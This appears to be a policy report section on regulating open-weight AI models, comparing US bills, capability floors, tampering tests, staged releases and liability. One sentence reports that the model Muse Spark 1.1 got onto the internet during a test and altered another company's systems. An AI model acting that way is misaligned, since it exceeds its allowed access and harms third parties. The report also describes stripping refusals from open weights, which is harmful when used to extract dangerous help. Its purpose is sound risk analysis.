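In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that publishing a model's weights shouldn't excuse a developer from reducing the risks. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes a general ban on open models but thinks campaigners against one went too far when they won these models an exemption from the government's risk review.

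Meta's Muse Spark models are the clearest example. During a cybersecurity test, the closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a mistake in the test set-up and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that it would be strange to test the first model and exempt the second because more people will have access to it.

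MacCarthy also rejects the argument that reviewing removable safeguards is pointless, because people can remove safety features from closed models too, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their outputs. That is true but a weak reply, since the provider of a closed model can refuse a fine-tuning job or close an account, and the publisher of an open one can't. MacCarthy mentions a researcher who asked an open-weight model how to make poliovirus after someone had removed its safeguards, and got an answer. The example doesn't establish whether the answer was correct, but it shows how little protection refusals provide once the weights are public.

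The federal programme reportedly evaluates hacking abilities, which an open-weight model keeps when someone removes its refusals. Testers can remove the refusals themselves and measure the remaining abilities, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Removable safeguards are therefore a good reason to change the test rather than skip it. The case for testing before release is stronger for open weights, because the developer can act on a bad result only before publishing them.

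The administration's other concern deserves more weight. A voluntary review might delay American open-weight developers while Chinese ones carried on as before. But the delay could be short, and British and American testers did examine a hosted version of Kimi K3 before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. CAISI also tests open models after release, but the government is then choosing to learn about them when it can no longer influence the release.

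The exemption also fails to reward careful developers. An American company that filters its data and pays for tampering tests is treated the same as one that publishes a dangerous model with no safeguards. If the government wanted to encourage open models but not careless ones, it could review both and give faster decisions to developers who submit good evidence.

### Federal bills

Members of Congress, Senate negotiators and Anthropic have all drafted federal rules for the most capable models, but none of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Open weights are difficult for all of them to handle because a government has to issue any order before the weights are published. With a hosted model, it can order the company to suspend access weeks after launch and still prevent most of the harm.

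Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, after circulating a discussion draft in June. It would require independent evaluators to assess companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the Act with a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers and that *Politico* published on 16 October. Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The table shows the main differences.

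| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Must meet standards and licensing requirements | Can certify themselves |
| State action against a dangerous model | Overrides state frontier AI laws | Also stops state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |
| Company security, loss of containment and AI that does AI research | Weaker provisions | Better provisions, in Hashim's view |

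Weak standards for evaluators would matter a great deal for open weights. Evaluators would compete for developers' business, and a developer would have good reason to hire one that tested only the released model, because a tampering test costs more and is more likely to find problems. To prevent this, a law would have to require tampering tests or let a government agency set the standards. Hashim reports that Anthropic's draft does not allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model.

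Under Anthropic's draft, the department would also have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model might cause the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from releasing the model.

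These safeguards against government overreach matter because a careless official could badly damage a company. But a developer could publish its weights while the court was still reviewing the evidence. For open-weight models, this procedure would work only if the developer had to wait for the decision or the court could immediately order a short delay. After criticism of the draft, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

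Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the talks as they stood in mid-September, before the negotiators had published any text. Under the bill, developers would have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and the company could then challenge the decision in court. This sequence suits open weights better than Anthropic's, because the weights would stay private during the dispute.

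The Senate bill would apply only to models with the most advanced capabilities, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. If lawmakers define "most advanced" by comparison with the best current models, open-weight models might never qualify, because they trail by several months. A model is no less dangerous once a better one appears, and a fixed threshold for dangerous capability would cover a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro however much better the leading models became.

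Another discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, may go furthest. Its critics say that it would require a licence to publish models and would apply to fine-tuned versions. Such a law would cover the low-compute modifications that the EU's rule for modifiers misses. But it would also affect the many people who fine-tune models for harmless reasons, unless lawmakers limited it to changes that remove safeguards or add dangerous capabilities.

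## Where could a rule draw the line between safeguarded and unmitigated releases?

A rule should mainly draw the line by what an attacker could do with a model after tampering with its weights, and apply only to models capable enough for this to matter. A rule that requires a particular precaution, such as data filtering, would be easier to enforce but would allow some dangerous models and block some harmless ones. A duty of care lets courts respond to carelessness, but only after harm has occurred. Staged release gives people time to gather evidence, though someone still has to decide what evidence is good enough.

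### Why a capability floor should come first

A capability floor is a level of dangerous ability below which a developer needs no special safeguards. Suppose a student publishes a small language model that can't answer basic questions about viruses. Filtering virology out of its training data would protect nobody, because the model is too weak to help make a weapon even if someone tampered with it. Amodei's *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) proposes mandatory tests that would also exempt weaker models.

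A floor also keeps the regulator's workload manageable. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a proposal from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. Nobody could run a serious tampering test on all of them. The models also vary widely in size. Even among the ten most downloaded, some were about 400 times larger than others.

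The regulator should measure the floor on a model with its refusals removed, since refusals can make a capable model look weak. The test can be light: a developer could remove the refusals with a few dozen training examples, give the model a public set of questions, and stop there if it scored close to chance. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) sets out the underlying principle that, of two equally effective tests, the less burdensome should be chosen. Researchers still have to work out which tests are equally effective, so a less burdensome test needs a wide margin of safety.

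The cheap test suits models that are weak overall. If a model is good at everything except virology, its developer has probably filtered the data, and the regulator needs to know how easily an attacker could restore that knowledge. Such a model should get the full test even if it scores close to chance on the cheap one.

The floor also has to differ by harm. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of NTIA's 2024 review, warned that restrictions tied to specific benchmarks could miss important risks, such as sexual images made with small models. A floor for hacking or biology could exempt most small models, but one for image generators could exempt very few.

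#### The case for safeguards on every model

The opposing view is that every release should have some safeguards, however weak the model. Tests can miss abilities that users later discover, and by then the developer can't recall the weights. Exempting models below a capability floor also gives developers a reason to aim just below it. And weak models can still do everyday harm to vulnerable users.

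These are good reasons to ask for precautions that take little effort, but not to require tamper-resistant safeguards from everyone. Some researchers publish raw base models, which have had no training in how to behave, because they want to study or fine-tune them in that state. A rule that required refusals would make these models unsuitable for this research, and an attacker could remove the refusals anyway.

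Tse and colleagues combine the two views. Their November 2026 framework covers only models that approach or match the frontier in a dangerous field. But even a model in its green zone, whose weights the developer may publish in full, needs baseline safety practices, documentation and a way for users to report problems. A law could similarly require every developer to provide basic documentation, require companies that offer a chatbot to the public to make it refuse harmful requests, and reserve the expensive requirements for models above the floor.

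### Why open models may need a lower threshold

Tse and colleagues judge a release on four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment:** where and how people use the model, and who can oversee them.
- **Threat source:** who or what might cause harm, from criminals to careless users and faults in the model.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do that makes the harm possible.
- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

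A release crosses the threshold when the environment, the threats and the model's abilities together create more risk than society can absorb. An open-weight model arguably reaches it at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because more people can misuse it and nobody can monitor them or close their accounts.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people try to use a model for a serious attack, and officials will tolerate one expected success. If a hosted provider stops 90% of these people, 100 remain, so officials can tolerate a model that gives each of them a 1% chance of success. If the weights are public and nobody stops them, officials can tolerate only a 0.1% chance for each person, so the tolerable level of ability is ten times lower.

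The size of the adjustment depends on how good the hosted safeguards are. If users can easily get around them, the provider might stop only half the attackers, and the open model's threshold would be lower by only a factor of two. A regulator also has to avoid counting the safeguards twice. Tse and colleagues assess hosted models with their safeguards in place and open models after an attacker has fine-tuned them. In the example, an average attacker has a 0.1% chance of success with either model once the hosted safeguards are included. A regulator that already compares models this way should lower the open model's threshold further only if open weights would attract more attackers.

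Societal resilience is harder to turn into a rule. Tse and colleagues say that the same model could be above the threshold in one society and below it in another, depending on each society's defences when the model is released. This makes sense for a service that a company can restrict by country, but published weights reach every country at once, including those whose hospitals run old software. A developer that considered only its home country's defences would overlook many of the people at risk.

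The framework also has developers weigh the four dimensions together, without a separate test or numerical limit for each. This lets a conscientious developer use judgment, but a regulator would struggle to enforce it, because two developers could reach opposite conclusions about similar models and both claim to have followed the framework.

Its yellow zone, where developers should restrict or stage a release, is the most relevant to safeguards. Tse and colleagues write that once the weights are public, the remaining risk depends largely on whether the safety training survives further training, and they accept that it often doesn't. Many yellow-zone models should therefore stay on hosted services, or go only to approved users, until someone finds a safeguard that lasts. If a developer publishes the weights and later decides that the model belongs in the red zone, the developer can only help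 others prepare.

### Requiring a particular measure

The simplest rule would require a named precaution, such as filtering material on hazardous biology out of the training data. To prove compliance, the developer would hand over the filter, the filter's error rates and its training records. The developer would also know before training started what the rule required.

A rule that required developers to filter dangerous knowledge out of training data would wrongly approve models whose developers filtered badly, and models that regained the knowledge from synthetic data or a stronger model. It would wrongly reject a weak model trained on unfiltered data, or a capable one whose developer had found a better method. Laws also change more slowly than research. If lawmakers had required unlearning in 2024, developers might still be using it today, although attackers can usually reverse it with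 a little fine-tuning.

Filtering pretraining data takes little computing power, although designing and checking a filter takes expert staff. However, many small developers start from someone else's published weights. They can't filter data the model has already been trained on, so a filtering requirement would have to apply to whoever did the pretraining.

### Requiring a result

A regulator could instead set a limit on dangerous capabilities and require the model to stay below it after tampering. A worst-case evaluation with a stated attack budget would test whether it does. The developer could use filtering, a new method or no safeguard, provided the model passed.

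This rule comes closest to what the public cares about, but its errors depend on the test. A dangerous model could pass if the testers' attack on it is weak, and a model could wrongly fail because it does well on written questions that have little to do with real attacks. Officials would have to decide which error they would rather risk. For biology, where one mistake could cause a pandemic, they should probably accept more wrongly delayed models than they would for repairable harms.

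Regulators would also have to choose between a fixed limit on risk and a comparison with existing open models. A comparison lets risk build up from one release to the next. A fixed limit avoids this, but it would block some releases that add almost nothing to what people can already download.

dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, an essay by Dries Buytaert, who founded the website software Drupal, would set a higher bar for blocking a release. A government would need clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. The second condition is sensible, because a ban achieves little if people can get an equally capable model elsewhere. But if officials demand clear evidence of danger, uncertainty always favours publication, which is the one decision that nobody can reverse.

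Testing is a fixed cost, so it burdens small developers most. A $1 million tampering test would add 25% to the cost of a $4 million training run, but only 0.5% to that of a $200 million one. A capability floor would spare most small developers this expense. For the rest, a government institute could run the test, or the regulator could accept results from a very similar model.

### A duty of reasonable care

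Lawmakers could also let courts decide after an incident whether the developer had been careless, instead of setting a technical standard. The injured person would need to show that a careful developer would have acted differently and that doing so would have prevented the harm. Courts could then respond to dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

Proving that a particular model contributed to an attack would often be difficult, because investigators may never learn which one the attacker ran at home. Courts could also misjudge what counted as careful. Few open-weight developers publish tampering tests, so a court might accept their absence as normal. Another court might use hindsight to blame a developer for a misuse that few experts had expected.

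Compensation works best when the harm is limited and the company can pay, as when a large company compensates the victims of a data theft. No start-up could pay for the harm caused by a pandemic. A duty to compensate costs a small developer little before release, apart from legal advice and perhaps insurance. After an incident, though, a single lawsuit could ruin the developer even if it won. A developer with few assets might also ignore the duty, since it has little to lose.

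### Staged release

The government could require developers to widen access in steps. NTIA considered this option in 2024, along with licences and outright bans. It also noted an argument that US free-speech law protects the publication of weights, which could be an obstacle to any rule that delays publication.

Thinking Machines Lab explains what each stage can contribute. Defenders who get early access can find and repair weaknesses. Vetted researchers who can examine the weights can measure what the model could do at worst. Monitored public access then shows how people try to misuse it. The company adds a stage that many plans leave out, in which users fine-tune a model that stays on the provider's servers. They can adapt the model to their needs, while the provider can still watch for abuse and withdraw access. (Thinking Machines sells such a service, called Tinker.)

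The developer would need evidence from each stage that the next is safe enough. That evidence can mislead, because misuse of a monitored service shows only part of what people would do in private. A regulator could also err by approving the release of the weights just because enough weeks had passed, or by demanding more evidence indefinitely. Small developers would have to pay for hosting and vetting, which is a heavy burden for a university group that only wants to publish a file.

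#### Inkling and GLM-5.3

Thinking Machines tested Inkling and its smaller version before publishing their weights. Four outside organisations got early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, and Apollo Research for deception and sabotage, while FAR.AI tested whether the model would help with weapons and hacking. Thinking Machines also fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests. The altered versions gave no new help with weapons or hacking, and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

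Thinking Machines Lab therefore concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. It gave no credit for refusals, which it doesn't regard as a durable safeguard. This was a sound way to measure added risk, but the answer depended on what other companies had already published. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise OpenAI's similar decision on gpt-oss in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* for resting on "a moving target" and having no outside oversight. Inkling had outside testers, but Thinking Machines Lab still made the decision.

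Z.ai couldn't have used the same argument for GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. According to Z.ai's documentation, as reported in Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model's hacking abilities had developed faster than expected. It scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2. On a test of finding vulnerabilities, it scored 84.5, slightly ahead of two leading closed models, but it trailed both at exploiting vulnerabilities.

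Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, after what it described as two extra weeks of safety evaluation. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Axios reports that Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs and acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people used the weights.

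The two-week delay may have helped some defenders, but later tests suggest it did not make the weights much harder to misuse. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor, say Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards".

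GLM-5.3's licence adds little protection against attacks. 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service. These few very large companies are among the users least likely to launch an attack.

#### Who decides when to open the weights?

Thinking Machines Lab and Özcan and colleagues both want access to depend on evidence, but they disagree about who should judge the evidence. Thinking Machines describes decisions that a developer makes for itself. It says the stages need not end in publication, and that a model held back today might become safe to publish as defences improve. Özcan and colleagues want government AI institutes to help set common thresholds, so that one company can't publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

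Under their proposal, most models could stay open. If a model exceeded the thresholds but was valuable for science, researchers could apply for approval to download it, much as they apply for access to medical data from UK Biobank. Others could use it in a "sandbox", which lets them run experiments without getting the weights. They write that "if a model cannot be released safely, it must not be released at all", so some models might never qualify for any form of open release.

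Common thresholds are better suited to a law than thresholds each developer sets for itself, because developers have money and reputation at stake. Letting approved researchers download an unmitigated model is a weaker option, since one careless or dishonest researcher could put the weights online for everyone. Giving researchers access in a sandbox avoids this risk but costs more to run.

Neither proposal sets a threshold for dangerous ability. Thinking Machines Lab admits that it hasn't yet settled what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage or prevent it from doing so. Without such criteria, a regulator could only check that the developer had gone through the stages. A law should therefore require developers to release models in stages, run the tests during the early stages, and publish the weights only if the model passes.

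### Applying the rules to four releases

Suppose regulators are concerned about biological weapons and have to judge four invented releases:

- **The filtered model** is highly capable, but its developer removed dangerous biology from the training data. It has no refusal training. Testers attack it on a realistic budget, and it stays below the limit.
- **The refusing model** is equally capable and knows dangerous biology, but its developer trained it to decline questions about it. Testers remove the refusals, and it exceeds the limit.
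- **The weak model** is a small base model with no safeguards. It stays far below the limit even after tampering.
- **The stripped copy** is the refusing model after a hobbyist has removed its refusals and put it online.

The table shows how each rule would probably treat them without a capability floor.

| Release | Required measure (filtering) | Required result | Reasonable care | Staged release |
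|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | Allowed | Allowed | Probably careful enough | Weights published after testing |
| Refusing model | Blocked | Blocked | Probably careless, if the developer knew how easily people could remove the refusals | Stays hosted |
| Weak model | Blocked | Allowed | Careful enough | Weights published after a needless delay |
| Stripped copy | Blocked, but the hobbyist could never have complied | Blocked | The hobbyist is careless, and the original developer may be too | Too late, because the original weights are already public |

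The floor should come first because a filtering requirement would otherwise block the weak model for lacking a safeguard it doesn't need, and staging would delay its release without any benefit. With a floor, all four rules would allow the release.

Whether the refusing model counts as safeguarded depends on what the rule measures. A rule that required refusal training instead of filtering would allow the refusing model and block the filtered one, even though the filtered model is safer. A rule that accepted any safeguard would allow both. A rule that required a particular result would treat the refusing model as an unmitigated release, because testers can remove its safeguard within the attack budget.

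These verdicts cover only biology, so the filtered model might still fail a separate test for hacking. Because it doesn't refuse requests, it might also be unsuitable for a public chatbot, though a company building one could add refusals.

If a rule requires a model to pass a safety test with its refusals removed, the original model and the hobbyist's stripped copy get the same result. Had the original failed that test and stayed private, the hobbyist would have had nothing to strip. If the rule requires only refusal training, the original is legal but the copy isn't. That would treat the hobbyist as the source of all the danger, although the developer supplied all the dangerous knowledge.

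### Who is responsible for a derivative?

Tse and colleagues regard this as an open question. Buytaert proposes that each person or company should answer for the decisions that only they could make. Model creators would answer for testing and release, distributors for a file's origin and integrity, product builders for what their systems are allowed to do, and users for deliberate misuse. Buytaert compares this to drink-driving in the United States, where the driver is responsible, but in many states a bar that served a visibly drunk customer can also be liable.

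That list has no separate entry for someone who alters a model and passes it on, but the principle covers them. The hobbyist chose to remove the refusals and publish the result, and should be responsible for that. The original developer should share the responsibility because it decided what the model learned and whether to publish the weights, and could easily have predicted that someone would remove the refusals. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards have appeared since its release.

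Developers could cite Buytaert's point that Drupal isn't responsible when a fraudster uses its code to build a website. This is a fair defence for most models, which provide no special help with serious crime. It is much weaker if tests have already shown that the developer's model is dangerous without its refusals, because the developer then knew of the danger when it released the model.

The attack budget is a reasonable way to divide responsibility. The original developer would answer for changes an attacker could make within the budget, and the modifier alone would answer for changes that took more. If someone spent $20 million teaching a harmless model to design pathogens, blaming the original developer would make no sense. A developer whose model had passed an honest and independent test should also have a defence if someone later found a cheaper attack, because otherwise careful developers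 would face the same liability as careless ones.

People who modify models for ordinary purposes should have lighter duties. Before publishing a model fine-tuned for customer service, a company could quickly check that it still refuses harmful requests. The company shouldn't have to repeat a million-dollar tampering test unless it has added dangerous knowledge to the model. The capability floor should apply here too, since removing the refusals from a weak model creates little serious risk.

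Hosting sites control whether the public can find a copy stripped of its safeguards. But Casper and colleagues note that platforms such as Hugging Face struggle to identify models that break their rules, because they host so many models and tampering tests take so much computing power. Regulators could not reasonably require a site to test every upload. A site could more easily record which model each upload came from, and remove a copy when a regulator or the original developer reports it.

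## What would a two-track regime encourage developers to do?

A two-track regime would encourage developers to build durable safeguards if these cost less than complying with the heavier duties, and if cosmetic safeguards didn't also qualify for the lighter ones. If the costs were slightly different, the same regime would encourage developers to fake the safeguards, publish from another country or keep their weights private. The closest real example, the EU's ban on nudification systems, took effect only on 2 December 2026, so most predictions about how developers would respond still rest on argument rather than observed behaviour.

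### What a developer would compare

Suppose a company wants to publish a capable model's weights, and can get onto the lighter track by filtering dangerous biology out of its training data. It pays for the filter and loses some sales because the model knows less. In return it avoids the extra duties, delay and liability of the heavier track. Filtering pays if

filter cost + lost sales < duties, delay and liability avoided.

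If the company spends $1 million on the filter, loses $4 million in sales and saves $10 million through the lighter track, filtering leaves it $5 million better off. These figures are invented, like the others in this comparison, but $1 million is a plausible cost for the filter. The filter in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments used 0.83% of the computing power for training, which would come to about $1 million on a $120 million training run, excluding staff costs. The $10 million saving might consist of $2 million for tests and paperwork, $5 million in sales lost to delay, and $3 million for liability (a 1% chance of a $300 million payout, for example).

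Lost sales are the hardest part to predict. The company could lose up to $9 million in sales and still break even. A narrow biology filter might cost far less than that, while one that removed hacking skills could cost far more by making the model worse at programming. The loss can be large when users want what the filter removes, as the fate of Stable Diffusion 2.x suggests.

The company also has to pay for the filter before knowing whether the regulator will accept it. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected gain is $10 million × *p* − $5 million, which is negative when *p* is below 50%. A vague standard therefore weakens the incentive even if the reward is generous.

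### Three changes to the figures

The table varies one factor at a time. Each figure is the company's gain or loss compared with publishing an unfiltered model and accepting the heavier duties.

| Situation | Filtering properly | Best alternative | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | +$5 million | $0 (accept the heavier duties) | Filter |
| A cosmetic filter costing $0.2 million passes a weak audit | +$5 million | +$9.8 million | Cosmetic filter |
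| Publishing abroad avoids the duties and costs $3 million | +$5 million | +$7 million | Publish abroad |
| A rival's unfiltered model raises lost sales to $12 million | −$3 million | $0 (accept the heavier duties) | Don't filter |

A cosmetic filter removes a few obvious documents, so it costs almost nothing and loses no sales. A better audit can deter the company from using one without catching every case. If a company that fails the audit is only moved to the heavier track, the audit has to catch a cosmetic filter at least 48% of the time to make proper filtering the better choice. An added fine of $10 million lowers that threshold to 24%, and a fine of $38 million lowers it to 10%. But a regulator that can impose heavy fines also needs to distinguish a deliberately cosmetic filter from an honest attempt that failed, or careful companies will stay off the lighter track.

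Publishing abroad beats filtering in this example as long as it costs less than $5 million. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, makes a broader version of this objection, predicting that a regulatory agency would create long queues for testing and handicap American companies against Chinese ones, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). His prediction is about regulation in general, and a lighter track could shorten the queue for safeguarded models. Raising the duties on unfiltered models wouldn't remove the incentive to move. If the heavier track cost $20 million instead of $10 million, filtering and moving would each become $10 million more attractive, and moving would still be $2 million cheaper than filtering. A $3 million grant for filtered models would make filtering the cheaper choice, because the company would get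 the grant only if it stayed. How much a company saves by moving depends on whether a government can apply its rules to weights published abroad.

**The rival's release** could raise or lower the sales the company loses by filtering. It could lose more because customers who want the missing knowledge can now go elsewhere. But if the rival's model is good and cheap enough, the company might lose those customers even without a filter, so filtering would cause fewer of the lost sales. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* says Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed within one percentage point of leading American models at roughly a fifth of the price, so this kind of competition already exists. The public also benefits less from the filter because foreign open models will remain available whatever the US requires of American developers, as Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American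 AI* points out.

### What supporters hope for

A two-track regime could, first, encourage developers to invest in safeguards that last. At present, a company that pays for a good filter gets little in return, because most of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise have suffered an attack. A lighter track for safeguarded models would reward the developer financially for part of that benefit. It might also increase interest in methods such as GRAM, which let a company keep selling the full model to vetted customers and so lose fewer sales.

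The regime could also give cautious companies a lawful way to release models openly. Suppose that publishing the weights is worth $6 million more to a company than offering the model only as a hosted service. If every open release carried extra duties that cost $10 million to meet, the company would keep the model closed. If filtering cost $5 million in total and removed those duties, the company would publish the weights and be $1 million better off.

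Developers would also need someone to confirm that their safeguards work, and some laws are already creating demand for outside checks. In July 2026, Illinois adopted a law that requires major frontier developers to get annual independent audits, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). In September, California adopted SB 813, which sets up independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors.

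But these audits may not involve any tampering. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that both Californian laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. An auditor could do this well by reading a company's procedures, without examining the weights. The registry also isn't due until January 2029, which is a long time for open-weight models.

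A federal draft would create more demand for testing. IAPP's *A view from DC* says the Obernolte-Trahan framework, the draft behind the FRONTIER Act, would require licensed private verifiers to audit large developers twice a year. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an op-ed in favour of the bill, supports using private verifiers because adequate tests don't exist yet and someone has to develop them fast. Paying customers might speed that up. IAPP adds that the draft would shield verifiers from liability, which would attract more of them but also make it less risky for them to approve a bad safeguard.

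### How it could go wrong

The most likely failure of a two-track regime is that developers would treat it as a box-ticking exercise, because they already do this when nobody checks. Alibaba's statement about filtering Wan's training data, for example, is a single sentence. A regulator that accepted statements with so little detail would receive more of them.

Tuning a safeguard to the test is a subtler problem. A developer that knows the attack and the questions can build a safeguard that resists that attack and little else. The researchers whose tamper-resistant methods passed their own tests but failed outside ones probably weren't cheating, and they had much less money at stake than a company seeking the lighter track would. Regulators could keep some questions and attacks secret and change them often, but secrecy would also lower an honest developer's chance of acceptance, because it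 can't easily prepare for a test it hasn't seen.

A safeguard that passes can also create false assurance, because attacks on models get cheaper every year. A certificate issued in January may be wrong by December, when the developer can no longer withdraw the weights, although the regulator could still revoke the developer's status for its next model. Supporters of verification compare it with Underwriters Laboratories' safety certification of products such as electrical goods, as a witness did at a hearing on an Ohio bill, according to Citizen Portal. The comparison is limited because people don't keep looking for cheaper ways to make certified electrical goods dangerous.

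#### When weak rules reduce safety

A weak rule can leave products less safe than they would be with no rule. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modelled how a company that creates a general AI model interacts with a specialist that adapts it for sale. The creator chooses how much safety to build in, the specialist can then add more, and they share the revenue.

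An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose each unit of safety in the finished product brings in $4 million, which the two companies split equally. Each company's safety costs are $1 million times the square of the units it adds, so one unit costs $1 million and two cost $4 million. Without regulation, each company adds one unit, and the product brings in $8 million. The creator receives $4 million, spends $1 million on safety and keeps $3 million.

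Suppose a regulator requires the specialist to reach 1.8 units. The creator can then choose to add no safety, because the specialist will have to supply all 1.8 units. The creator's revenue drops to $3.6 million, but it has no safety costs, so its profit rises by $600,000. The specialist accepts this because it still makes a small profit, and the finished product has 1.8 units of safety instead of two. If the regulator also requires one unit from the creator, the total returns to two.

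Laufer and colleagues find that weak rules applied only to the company that fine-tunes a model can backfire in a wide range of cases, while suitable standards for both that company and the original developer can improve safety and leave both better off. This result is theoretical. It assumes that customers pay more for safety, and it leaves out people who remove safeguards on purpose. Still, it is a reason to avoid a lighter track that requires only a token effort from the original developer and relies on everyone who fine-tunes the model to make up the difference.

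#### Keeping models closed

A company that sells access to a hosted model may decide that releasing open weights isn't worth the trouble. Brookings argues that rules penalising open weights would favour closed companies at home and give other countries the lead in open models. This is a good argument against heavy duties on all open releases. It is weaker against a two-track regime, which penalises only some releases, but it would be strong again if hardly any safeguard could pass, as may well be the case now for hacking.

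### Who would bear the cost?

#### Small developers

A start-up gains less from the lighter track than a large company does, because it has fewer sales to lose while it waits for approval and can't pay much in damages. A $1 million filter that saves a large company $10 million might save a start-up only $800,000, so the start-up would rationally leave it out. The lighter track would then mostly benefit companies that could have afforded the heavier one.

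Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Sacks and others see a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Xinhua reports that OpenAI supported both of California's audit laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they could add to regulatory fragmentation. OpenAI's support doesn't show that the rules hurt competitors, since a company can have a selfish reason to back a sensible law.

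Governments can reduce the disadvantage to small developers by sharing the fixed costs. For example, a public institute could maintain a good filter and let them use it. Developers who build on someone else's weights could qualify for the lighter track if the original model passed and they hadn't added anything dangerous.

#### Defenders

The company in the example counts the customers it loses, but it has no reason to count people who would have used the weights for free. If a filter makes the model useless to a hospital's security team investigating a break-in, the $4 million doesn't include that loss, because the team pays the developer nothing. A developer may therefore filter too much when the reward is large, just as it may filter too little when there is none.

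Filtering knowledge out of a model can hinder defenders more than training the model to refuse. A security team with the weights can remove refusals in an afternoon, but restoring missing knowledge takes data and expertise. If developers had filtered hacking knowledge out of every good open-weight model, Hugging Face would have had no good model to use in July, when closed models refused to help with its investigation.

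These losses are a reason to reward narrow filters. The regulator could withhold extra credit for removing subjects outside the danger it is targeting, and ask developers to report how much the filter hurts ordinary biology or security work. Giving vetted users access to a hosted copy of the full model could make up for much of the loss in biology, but less of the loss in security.

### What rewards could governments offer?

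Relief from duties only benefits developers where those duties exist. A government can also give developers a reason to stay in the country by offering benefits they wouldn't otherwise have.

#### Liability protection

California considered this reward for almost 18 months before passing SB 813. The March 2025 version gave developers immunity from civil claims over harm caused by an AI model that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). By May, the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described a weaker benefit, a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. A court would assume that a certified developer had been careful unless an injured person proved otherwise.

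The bill stalled that year. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom, a group that backed it, planned to return with changes to the kind of legal protection on offer. The law that Newsom signed is voluntary. A summary from the office of its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, lists verification organisations, requirements for their independence and working groups on standards, but no protection from lawsuits. Without that protection, developers would probably volunteer mainly for the sake of their reputation.

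Full immunity would be a poor reward for certification, because a certified open-weight developer would have no financial reason to act on a new attack it heard about the week before release. A presumption in the developer's favor is better because the developer can lose it. Making the developer prove that it deserved protection would be safer still, since the developer, not the injured person, has the training records and test results.

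#### Government purchasing

Governments buy a lot of software and can favour safeguarded models in their purchasing without passing a new safety law. StateScoop reports that California already requires AI vendors seeking state contracts to address risks such as bias, civil rights violations and harmful content. At the Ohio hearing, the same witness said that public schools and health-care buyers might prefer vendors with a verification mark.

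These buyers mainly want a product that behaves well for their own pupils and patients. They have no particular reason to pay extra for a model that a stranger would find hard to retrain for making pathogens. A purchasing rule would therefore have to require tamper resistance explicitly, and even then it would have little influence on a developer that earns most of its money elsewhere.

#### Research funding and computing grants

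Safeguard research suits public funding because every developer can use the results, so no single company has enough reason to pay for the work. Özcan and colleagues call for more targeted investment in safeguards for open weights, and The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* calls for more funding of safety work during pretraining. Computing grants could support the experiments that developers have least reason to run, such as training an otherwise identical model on unfiltered data to check whether the filter made a difference.

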